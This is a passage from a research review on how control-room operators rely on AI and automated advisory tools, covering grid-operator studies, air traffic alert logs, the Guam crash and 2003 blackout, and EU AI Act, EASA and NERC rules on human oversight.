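Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested GridOptions with all eight of its users, who were senior operators. Each had a session in the control room, filled in a questionnaire and worked through 11 small tasks. Four completed every task without help, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. Nobody failed a task. Three of the eight then did larger tasks and rated the tool's usability and their own workload.

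| Measure | Users | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 8 | 90 |
| Trust | 8 | 69.2 |
| Usability | 3 | 91.7 |
| Workload | 3 | 0 |

The trust score of 69 describes a moderately favourable attitude to AI decision-support tools in general. Viebahn and colleagues adapted Madsen and Gregor's questionnaire to ask about operators' confidence in such tools, familiarity with them and willingness to use them every day. The operators were unfamiliar with AI tools, neutral about relying on them and positive about their potential. The evaluation did not measure how often GridOptions is right.

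The usability score is high but comes from only three people, two of whom the researchers picked because they had done best on the small tasks. A workload of zero suggests that the larger tasks were easy for them. The tool's integration received the lowest usability ratings, 3 or 4 on a five-point scale.

The test included all eight users, so refusals could not have skewed the result. It provides little evidence about future users, though. If the eight were a random sample of operators who might use the tool later, the absence of failures among them would still be compatible with up to 31 percent of such operators failing a task.

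The larger gap is that no test case contained poor advice, so the evaluation could not test Viebahn and colleagues' claim that offering several options reduces over-reliance and under-reliance. They suggest adding weaker solutions in future tests. They also expect that people with less trust would check the tool more, and that a stressful situation might change the results.

Such a test would be harder to score than one for a tool with a single recommendation, because an operator can't simply accept or reject GridOptions. Over-reliance might mean choosing the best of four listed strategies when all four are inadequate and a phone call to a power station would have solved the problem. To detect that, researchers would need to include cases where the right answer is missing from the list and count how many operators look for a solution elsewhere.

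### From one-way advice to a dialogue

In the next study at TenneT, *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026), senior and regional operators thought aloud as they worked during two sessions in the control room. Their decisions depended heavily on how much time they had and how predictable the grid was. Operators have time to think a day ahead, when the forecasts disagree, but have to act fast in real time, when the problem is clear.

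Koster and colleagues therefore propose a different way of working with the software for each timeframe. A day ahead, the operator picks differing forecasts, asks for strategies for each, and looks for a plan that works under several of them. Within the day, the operator locks the parts of a plan that look sound and asks the software to improve the rest. After a sudden outage, the operator limits the search to one region and a few minutes of computing, then picks a plan from the results.

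This proposal would let operators use what they know to guide the search, which GridOptions does not yet allow. But the strategies it returns would then partly reflect the operator's assumptions. If an operator holds the wrong substation layout fixed, every strategy will contain it.

The proposed software would also keep checking an adopted plan against new forecasts and notify the operator when the plan stops working well. This would save operators a lot of repeated checking, but they would rely on the absence of a notification as a sign that the plan still works. A missed notification could leave them following a plan that no longer prevents the overload.

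Koster's (2025) thesis at TenneT, *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, describes operators searching for remedies across many separate systems when forecasts turn out wrong. The control room had gained one tool after another, each with its own screen. A new advisory tool adds to this load, even if its advice is good, unless it replaces an existing one.

### Other uses of AI on the grid

Other grid companies mostly report using AI for work outside the control room. PJM, a large grid operator in the eastern United States, held a meeting on AI in October 2026. *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026), a report on that meeting, names one tool that PJM already uses, HyperQ. It helps staff review applications from new power plants, for instance by checking documents that prove the applicant controls the site. Khan, PJM's chief strategy officer, lists forecasting,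 outage planning and operator training among the things AI tools can do, but does not say that PJM's operators use them for those purposes.

Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, a collection of the trade publication's 2026 coverage, similarly reports that utilities use learned models to forecast demand and weather, manage trees near power lines and coordinate small power sources. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, uses AI in customer service, inspections and the search for equipment that may fail. The New York Power Authority has used it to analyse drone data on vegetation.

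Some of these tools can still affect an operator's decisions. A control-room operator may never see the demand model but will plan around its forecast. If the forecast is wrong, the operator may make a bad decision without knowingly relying on AI. Questionnaires about trust in advisory tools would miss this reliance, because the operator may not know which numbers come from a learned model.

### What Nordic operators say

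Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026), in *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*, surveyed 15 grid operators in the Nordic countries. The operators saw automation as essential for a more volatile grid but worried about its reliability, the stress it could cause and the skills it would require. Past experience with too many tools and outdated systems had made them hesitant.

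*Being in Control*, an earlier thesis (Svensson, 2025), gives detailed results from what appears to be the same survey. The questions covered support tools and higher levels of automation in general, so the answers are not specifically about machine-learning tools.

| Statement | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More automated tools will make my tasks more efficient | 12 | 3 | 0 |
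| I am optimistic about more automated tools | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| My current tools improve my job performance | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| I am satisfied with my current tools | 4 | 2 | 9 |

The operators were thus more positive about future tools than about the ones they had. Their comments help explain why. They had too many tools, some very old, and new ones often arrived without a proper introduction. One engineer said that tools usually went into service before they were fully tested, and that training sometimes meant learning by doing. Another described frustration when complicated systems give wrong answers or fail just when operators depend on them, and thought operators would accept more automation if it were more reliable.

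Operators can reasonably judge a new tool partly by the old ones, since it may well have similar faults if the same organisation buys, tests and introduces it in the same way. But experience with old tools is weak evidence of a new model's accuracy, and an operator who has seen five bad launches could reject a good sixth tool. In Muir and Moray's pasteurisation experiment, distrust did not spread to independent components. In a control room, because tools are introduced in the same way, distrust may spread even between products that share no software.

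Some hesitation shows up as extra checking. One analyst said that staff double-checked everything and would rather calculate once and trust the process. Whether the checking is wasteful depends on how often the calculations are wrong and how serious an error would be, and the survey didn't measure either.

Fifteen answers also leave a wide margin of error. Even with a random sample, 9 dissatisfied operators out of 15 would imply only that between 32 and 84 percent of all operators were dissatisfied with their tools. This sample was not random, because Svensson sent the questionnaire through a contact person at each company, and some of these contacts never replied. The companies keep the size of their control-room staff confidential, so nobody can calculate what share of operators answered.

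Self-selection can distort such results even when everyone answers honestly. Suppose 100 operators receive a questionnaire, and 40 of them are dissatisfied with their tools. If 9 of the dissatisfied operators and 6 of the others reply, 60 percent of respondents will be dissatisfied. The survey could also understate dissatisfaction if the most frustrated operators are too busy to answer. Sending the questionnaire to more operators would not fix this unless a larger share of them replied.

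The comments are more useful than the percentages. One operator's comment is enough to show that a control room put a poorly tested tool into service, and the organisation can fix that without knowing how many other operators noticed.

### Alert logs from air traffic control

Logs can record how operators respond to a tool without relying on self-reports, as surveys do. Air traffic control has some of the best logs because radar records each aircraft's path before and after an alert. The alerts come from conventional software, not learned models, but researchers can still use the logs to test whether false alerts make working controllers ignore true ones.

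Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar data around 497 conflict alerts at five facilities. These alerts warn controllers that two aircraft may come too close. For each alert, the researchers determined whether it was true, whether an aircraft then changed course or altitude, how quickly the controller responded, and whether the aircraft lost the required separation.

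Overall, 47 percent of the alerts were false. Wickens and colleagues found no evidence of a cry-wolf effect. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not ignore more true ones or respond to them more slowly, and those facilities did not have more losses of separation. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

This is quite different from the laboratory, where most students in the experiment by Bliss and colleagues responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. The controllers' early responses suggest that the difference arose because they were already watching the aircraft on radar and did not need the alert to notice most conflicts, whereas the students had only the alarm to go on.

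The logs therefore don't show that controllers trusted the alerts. The Copenhagen dispatchers recognised most cardiac arrests without help, and controllers who responded correctly after an alert may likewise have already noticed the conflict. The alert matters most when the controller has overlooked a conflict, which is rare. About 263 of the alerts were true. If controllers had overlooked 2 percent of those conflicts until the alert sounded, the logs would contain only about five such cases, far too few to compare facilities.

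Comparing five facilities is also a weak test. A simple correlation across five points must exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant, so a moderate cry-wolf effect could easily go undetected. Facilities may differ in other ways too. One with busy, crossing traffic might have both more false alerts and more attentive controllers.

The false-alert rate was also fairly low compared with some others:

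| Source of alerts | Share false or a nuisance |
|---|---|
| Conflict alerts, five en-route facilities | 47% |
| Conflict alerts, en-route, FAA study | 62% |
| Low-altitude warnings, en-route, FAA study | 91% |
| Conflict alerts, West African upper airspace | 99% |

The two middle figures come from *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008), which estimated the share of nuisance alerts from how long alerts lasted and whether and when controllers responded. This makes the figures unsuitable for testing the cry-wolf effect. If a lack of response helps to classify an alert as a nuisance, a true alert that a jaded controller ignored could be misclassified as one.

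*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* examined logs from en-route centres, approach control and towers and found that controllers did not respond to most alerts. But many alerts were very brief, and a controller can hardly be blamed for ignoring one that disappears by itself. Counting responses without looking at the traffic would make these controllers seem much less attentive than they were.

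The last and most extreme figure in the table comes from *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), in which experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from 11 months and judged 313 false. Controllers there would have seen a true alert about once every five or six months. A machine-learning tool for rare events may have a false-alarm rate closer to this than to the 47 percent at the five facilities, so the absence of a cry-wolf effect at those facilities is little reassurance.

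Alert logs start with an alert, so they also can't show which checks controllers skipped because no alert had sounded. And they contain nothing from a facility that has turned its alerts off, as happened on Guam.

### A warning switched off on Guam

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 hit high ground while approaching Guam's airport at night. According to the FAA's *Boeing 747-300*, an account of the accident, 228 of the 254 people on board died.

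The radar system on Guam included a low-altitude warning for controllers, which used fixed rules to compare each aircraft's altitude with a minimum safe altitude for the area. *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), an exhibit from the crash investigation, describes why the system produced no alert. To eliminate numerous nuisance alerts, the FAA had limited the warning to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out. The ring made up less than 4 percent of the area inside its outer edge and was far from the airport. Staff had prepared these settings in March 1993, more than four years before the crash.

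The FAA (2022) has republished the US National Transportation Safety Board's findings on the accident. If the system had worked as first intended, a light and a sound would have warned the radar controller about 64 seconds before impact. The board judged that this was enough time for the controller to alert the tower, the tower to tell the crew, and the crew to avoid the accident.

The probable cause, however, was that the captain had not properly briefed or flown the approach and the other two crew members had not monitored it effectively. The board listed the inhibited warning as a contributing factor, along with the captain's fatigue and poor training. Three of the board's 36 findings concern the warning system.

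It is unclear how much the extra warning would have helped. A separate cockpit system called out that the ground was near, and the first officer said they should abandon the approach, but the captain did not react properly. The captain might have found a call from the tower harder to dismiss, or might have responded the same way.

In the Guam case, false alerts caused harm through an organisation's decision, rather than through individual responses as in the cry-wolf experiments. The organisation stopped the alerts for every controller and for future flights, whether or not any controller there had stopped believing them. A controller who ignores one alert can reconsider when the next one sounds, but after the change no controller received any.

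When false alarms are weighed against misses, even a warning that is wrong nine times in ten may be worth keeping if a miss can kill hundreds of people. The nuisance alerts still took up operators' attention, and the remedy should have been to reduce them at their source. Engineers could have changed the rules for the approaches that set them off, then checked that a dangerously low aircraft would still trigger the warning.

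### Silence during the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. In northern Ohio, the alarm software at the utility FirstEnergy had stopped working shortly after 2 p.m. The operators saw no notice of the failure on their screens, so for well over an hour they took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

During that time, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and shut down:

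| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | Alarms stop |
| 14:54 | The backup server also fails |
| 15:05 | First line lost |
| 15:08 | Computer staff restart a server and think that they have fixed the problem |
| 15:32 | Second line lost |
| 15:41 | Third line lost |
| 15:42 | An operator tells computer staff that the alarms are not working |

The operators had other evidence. A neighbouring utility phoned about a line that had tripped and reconnected, but an operator dismissed the report as wrong or irrelevant, partly because FirstEnergy's own system showed nothing. Paper charts on the wall had gone flat, and nobody seems to have noticed. The computer staff had received automatic messages that the servers were down, but they did not tell the operators or check with them that the alarms had come back.

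According to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*, a US-Canadian task force concluded that the operators "took no action" that might have contained the outage. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the final report by NERC, the North American body for grid reliability, attributes the outage to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations, including the failure to trim trees, and rejects the idea that a failed alarm processor was the cause.

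This was conventional software, but a machine-learning tool can fail silently in the same way. How easily an operator can tell a stopped tool from a quiet spell depends on how often alerts normally appear.

Suppose a control room gets ten alarms an hour at random times, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the alarm system has just frozen. After half an hour without an alarm, that chance has risen to about 1.5 percent. After an hour it is about 69 percent, because a working system would almost never stay quiet that long. Real alarms come in bursts, so the true figures would be lower, but a long silence should still make an operator suspicious.

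When a tool raises only one alert a week, operators can learn almost nothing from an hour of silence. The chance that the tool has frozen is still about 1 in 10,000, and it wouldn't change much until the silence had lasted many weeks. Control rooms therefore can't rely on operators to notice that a tool for rare emergencies has stopped. The screen needs to show when the tool last completed an assessment, and a separate system should raise an alarm if that was too long ago.

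### Hindsight and selection

Accident reports describe real failures in great detail, but they can make those failures look easier to avoid than they were. Investigators know the outcome, so they can pick out the one phone call that mattered. The operator who took it had many other calls and no reason to think this one was special. Judging whether dismissing it was a mistake requires knowing how often similar calls had been wrong or irrelevant.

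The definition of over-reliance requires that the operator could have known better. FirstEnergy's operators had several sources of contrary evidence, which makes the case for over-reliance fairly strong. The case is weaker for the first minutes after the alarms stopped, when no one had called and the silence looked just like an ordinary quiet spell.

Accident investigations also suffer from selection bias, because investigators study the days that ended in disaster and hardly anyone studies the days when operators did the same thing and nothing happened. Suppose operators work 10,000 shifts with an alarm system. They skip a manual check on 9,000 shifts, which have nine accidents, and make the check on the other 1,000, which have one. Investigators would find that operators had skipped the check before 90 percent of the accidents, even though the accident rate was 1 in 1,000 either way and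 the check made no difference.

The same goes for alerts that someone has switched off. The inhibited warning at Guam is on record because a crash followed. If other facilities had inhibited warnings for years without an accident, accident reports would be unlikely to mention it. Nor could those reports show how much safer controllers' other work became when they had fewer nuisance alerts.

Accidents are therefore poor evidence of how common over-reliance is or how much risk it adds, but they are much better evidence of how a system can fail. FirstEnergy's blackout alone shows that an alarm system can stop working without alerting anyone and that trained operators can miss the failure for more than an hour.

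### When a learned tool is involved

No official accident report from 2025 or 2026 appears to contain findings on how control-room operators relied on a learned advisory tool. This absence is weak evidence that such tools are safe. If 50 control rooms had each used one for a year without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 6 percent per control room per year. Not every accident would lead to such a finding, either, because investigators might not learn that a forecast or recommendation had come from a learned model.

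They might also be unable to find out what the tool had advised. An expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct an AI system's actions. Wilden reports that uneven outputs and outputs that nobody can audit are already holding back wider use of AI at utilities.

Regulators are still finding out which AI systems utilities use. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission gave electricity, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their AI policies. Utility Dive reported that the commission was concerned about a lack of transparency, among other risks. An investigator could learn from such a list that a control room used an advisory tool, but not what the tool recommended at a given moment.

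On Guam, investigators could calculate that a warning would have sounded 64 seconds before impact because they had the aircraft's path and the system followed fixed rules. To do the same for a learned tool, they would need the model version that was running and a record of the exact data it received, including which readings were late or missing. If engineers had since retrained the model, the new version might give different advice on the same data.

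Investigators would also need a record of what the screen showed. A tool may have calculated the right answer but displayed it below three others, or shown it for only a few seconds before new data replaced it. Without that record, investigators could not tell whether an operator ignored good advice or never had a chance to see it.

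## What regulators and operating rules require

As of December 2026, almost no binding rules govern how control room operators should use machine-learning advisory tools. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed requirements. The strictest apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including some used to supply electricity, gas, water and heating. These requirements were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review (2026).

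Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. Companies that follow an official standard can presume they comply with the matching parts of the Act. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

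| Text | Latest status |
|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk duties for critical infrastructure | Law, but applies only from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk duties for AI in regulated products | Law, but applies only from 2 August 2028 |
| European Commission guidelines on what is high-risk | Non-binding draft, May 2026 |
| European aviation specifications for trustworthy AI | Proposal, November 2025 |
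| White paper on AI in North American grid operations | Guidance, November 2024 |

Some tools may be permanently exempt from the high-risk duties. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities, however, must make their systems comply by 2 August 2030. Engineers may retrain a control-room model every year, so its exemption could depend on whether retraining counts as a significant design change.

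### Human oversight in the AI Act

Article 14 of the Act deals with human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, the provider of a high-risk system must supply it in a form that enables the people overseeing it to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
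- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or override its output, or decide not to use it
- stop it safely

The second item names automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to automatically rely or over-rely on a system's output. Article 14 does not mention the opposite error, under-reliance, which led dispatchers to make some wrong choices in the Swedish ambulance trial.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and they could not find the reason in its drafting history. They also argue that the law divides responsibility in a way that does not match the causes of automation bias. For example, a software company can put a warning in the manual, but it cannot decide how many screens an operator watches or how many people work the night shift.

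### Which grid tools count as high-risk

An advisory tool for critical infrastructure is high-risk only if it is a "safety component", helps run a listed kind of infrastructure, and is used by an organisation that a government has designated as critical. Chemical plants are not on the list, though AI built into a regulated product can be high-risk on other grounds.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) define a safety component narrowly, as one that directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm. Software that only informs, supports or optimises does not qualify. The draft's examples for power grids show how hard this line is to draw:

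| What the tool does | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions, such as grid stability | High-risk |
| Detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | Not high-risk |
| Warns the control centre of a coming outage, so that an operator can switch loads | Not high-risk |
| Forecasts grid imbalances, for example in 15-minute intervals | Not high-risk |

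The first two tools could easily be the same product, so a utility that wanted to avoid the high-risk duties would have a strong incentive to describe its tool as the second row does.

The Commission leaves out the outage warning because it is one precaution among several, takes no action itself, and does not cause an outage when it is false. These reasons address false alerts, but not the risk that operators will rely on the absence of a warning. Suppose operators without a tool miss 10 of every 100 developing overloads. They are given a tool that misses 5 in calm weather and 30 in storms, and over the years they stop checking for themselves. In storms they now miss 30 instead of 10, even though the tool controls no equipment. FirstEnergy's alarm software also controlled no equipment, and its failure contributed to the 2003 blackout.

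Article 14 singles out automation bias in systems that give people information or recommendations, but the draft interpreting the law excludes many of those systems, partly because a person makes the decision. The draft therefore treats the operator as a safeguard without requiring anyone to test how well that safeguard works.

A narrow definition of "safety component" still has an advantage, because if every demand forecast counted as one, utilities would have to spend time on paperwork for tools whose errors other systems would catch. But utilities could measure whether other systems, or people, would catch those errors.

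The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) may change. In the general part, the Commission notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the EU AI Act with authority. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, still treated the guidelines as a draft in early September.

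### Aviation, grid and nuclear guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is turning the AI Act's requirements into its own aviation rules (EASA, 2026). It sorts AI into levels by the role people play. Level 0 software analyses information with no link to a decision. Level 1 software, which includes advisory tools, assists a person who decides. Level 2 systems decide or act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems run with little or no human intervention. The conflict software that Spanish controllers tried in the TAPAS project was at Level 1 when it recommended a turn, and in effect at Level 2 when it carried out its own solutions.

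EASA wants explanations to suit the situation in which people use them. It also wants operators to have a workable role, with training, alerts and a way to override the system and recover. It warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal operations. Unlike Article 14, its guidance mentions under-trust as well as over-trust.

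EASA also has a test for whether the tools that aviation organisations use need formal qualification. A tool may not need it if someone fully and independently verifies the output, but does if people rely on the output in safety-related work without such a check. This is a better test than whether a person makes the final decision, because a person can decide without verifying anything. Full and independent verification is still a demanding standard. The AutoCAMS students who opened every reading and still followed the wrong diagnosis would not have met it, and neither would an operator whose gauge shares a sensor with the tool.

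None of this binds air traffic control yet. EASA proposed its detailed specifications in November 2025 and planned a second proposal in 2026 to add them to the rules for each part of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (2025). In June 2026 EASA published a proposed third issue of its technical concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3 and to more kinds of AI, and took comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

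For North American grids, NERC's November 2024 white paper offers guidance instead of rules. It lists questions for utilities to ask before they bring machine learning into real-time operations. According to the American Public Power Association's summary, NERC drew on an anonymised survey and interviews with industry decision-makers. These showed that some organisations were already using such tools in real-time operations, and that attitudes ranged from avoidance to enthusiasm. This is a useful sign of adoption, since utilities have publicly described few such uses. But decision-makers can report what their company has bought more reliably than how operators use it.

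The white paper attributes many early failures of new technology to neglect of how people and systems interact. It rejects the view of "humans as hazards" and says operators should be able to question the accuracy of a system's answers, which in effect leaves the final decision with them. It also warns that a tool will free operators' attention only if it does not add distractions and task switching. The experience of the operators at TenneT and the engineer who tested ACAT supports this warning.

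Nuclear plants fall largely outside the AI Act's rules for critical infrastructure. The European Commission excludes safety components used in nuclear energy production because other treaties and laws cover them, though a tool for the electrical side of a nuclear plant could still be included. Under these rules, a European plant would therefore not have to meet Article 14 for a tool like VIPER that diagnoses reactor pumps, but it might have to for one that protects the equipment that sends power to the grid.

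### Whether the demands improve reliance

Most of these requirements are to tell operators about automation bias, explain the tool's output, test and monitor the tool, and let a human decide.

Telling people about automation bias helps a little. In Skitka's experiment, a lesson on it reduced errors of commission but not omission, and many students using AutoCAMS followed a wrong diagnosis despite being warned to check it. Article 14 rests on the assumption that people who are aware of a bias can correct for it. There is better evidence for letting operators see the tool fail during training, but Article 14 does not specifically require this.

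Explanations have mostly failed to help people tell good advice from bad, except where they made the answer quick to check. These results give little support to a requirement to explain every output, which assumes that operators who understand a tool's reasons will notice its mistakes. EASA's wording is more flexible, because a grid tool could meet it by showing the resulting flow on each line instead of a list of influential inputs. EASA also wants explanations for organisations and regulators, but the experiments on users provide little evidence about how useful those would be. An engineer with a week to look for a fault may learn a lot from a list of influential inputs that would not help an operator with ten minutes.

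Testing and monitoring is the safest of the demands because it can reduce the number of wrong recommendations that reach operators, whatever their habits are. Experiments have not directly tested its effect on reliance, however. To rely on the tool more appropriately, operators would need the results in a form they can use. An overall accuracy figure is not enough, because it does not show which advice to doubt. The rule also depends on test results carrying over to emergencies, and even a long, clean record is little evidence that they will.

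A rule that leaves the decision to a human assumes that operators can recognise when they should overrule the tool. Letting a human decide does not in itself improve how operators rely on the tool. In the experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

### The operator's final say

Accountability is one reason to keep the final decision with the operator. Software bears no legal responsibility, as Choi and colleagues noted when they designed eGridGPT, and the public can reasonably expect somebody to answer for a blackout.

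Operators also have information that the tool lacks. They may know that a crew is working beside a line, or that the wind forecast has been too low all week. The engineer who tested ACAT rejected advice to cut off customers because he could see remedies that the tool never proposed.

Finally, conditions may arise that nobody foresaw. A learned model can give a confident answer in a situation unlike anything in its training data, and it may take a person to notice.

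This last argument can justify overrides that do harm on most days. Suppose operators' overrides cause 20 extra minor mistakes a year, and a blackout is as bad as 1,000 minor mistakes. The right to override is still worth keeping if it prevents at least one blackout every 50 years. The Swedish trial measured the everyday harm from overrides but could not measure this rare benefit, and no control room will have a long enough record of one tool to do so either.

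The objection is that operators often cannot use their formal authority. With ten minutes before a line overloads, they may not have time to find an alternative. In Copenhagen, the alert gave dispatchers no reason they could assess. Operators who have followed good advice for years may also have lost the skill to work without it. The Spanish controllers in TAPAS worried about this, as did many of the aviation professionals in an EASA survey. Respondents to that survey rated their acceptance of eight hypothetical AI applications at 4.4 out of 7 on average.

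Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German economic institute ZEW, makes the same complaint in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*: "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea." Requiring a human to decide can even make things worse if a company releases a weak tool because it expects someone to catch the errors. Accountability then becomes an argument against the rule, since the operator takes the blame for a mistake they had no fair chance of catching.

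Those who want operators to keep the final say can reply that the company should give them what they lack: tools that raise problems earlier, simulators that test a remedy in seconds, and some shifts without advice to keep in practice. This is a good answer for day-ahead planning and for many problems within the day, but it is much weaker when a decision must be made within seconds. If operators only have time to press "accept", the software is making the decision, and the company should test it to the standard for automatic systems instead of calling it an adviser.

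Another reply is to move part of the burden from the operator to the organisation. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a forum post, describes policy researcher Ben Green's proposal to require institutions to justify and evaluate their use of an AI system, subject to democratic review and approval. An institution has months to gather evidence that no operator could gather during a shift. But it cannot decide what to do about a particular line in a particular storm, so someone in the control room would still need the authority to refuse the tool's advice.

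The two kinds of oversight are compatible if the organisation has to show that the operator's authority works in practice. Before putting a tool into service, a grid company would have to test its own operators in a simulator, giving them wrong advice and only as much time to respond as a real overload would allow.
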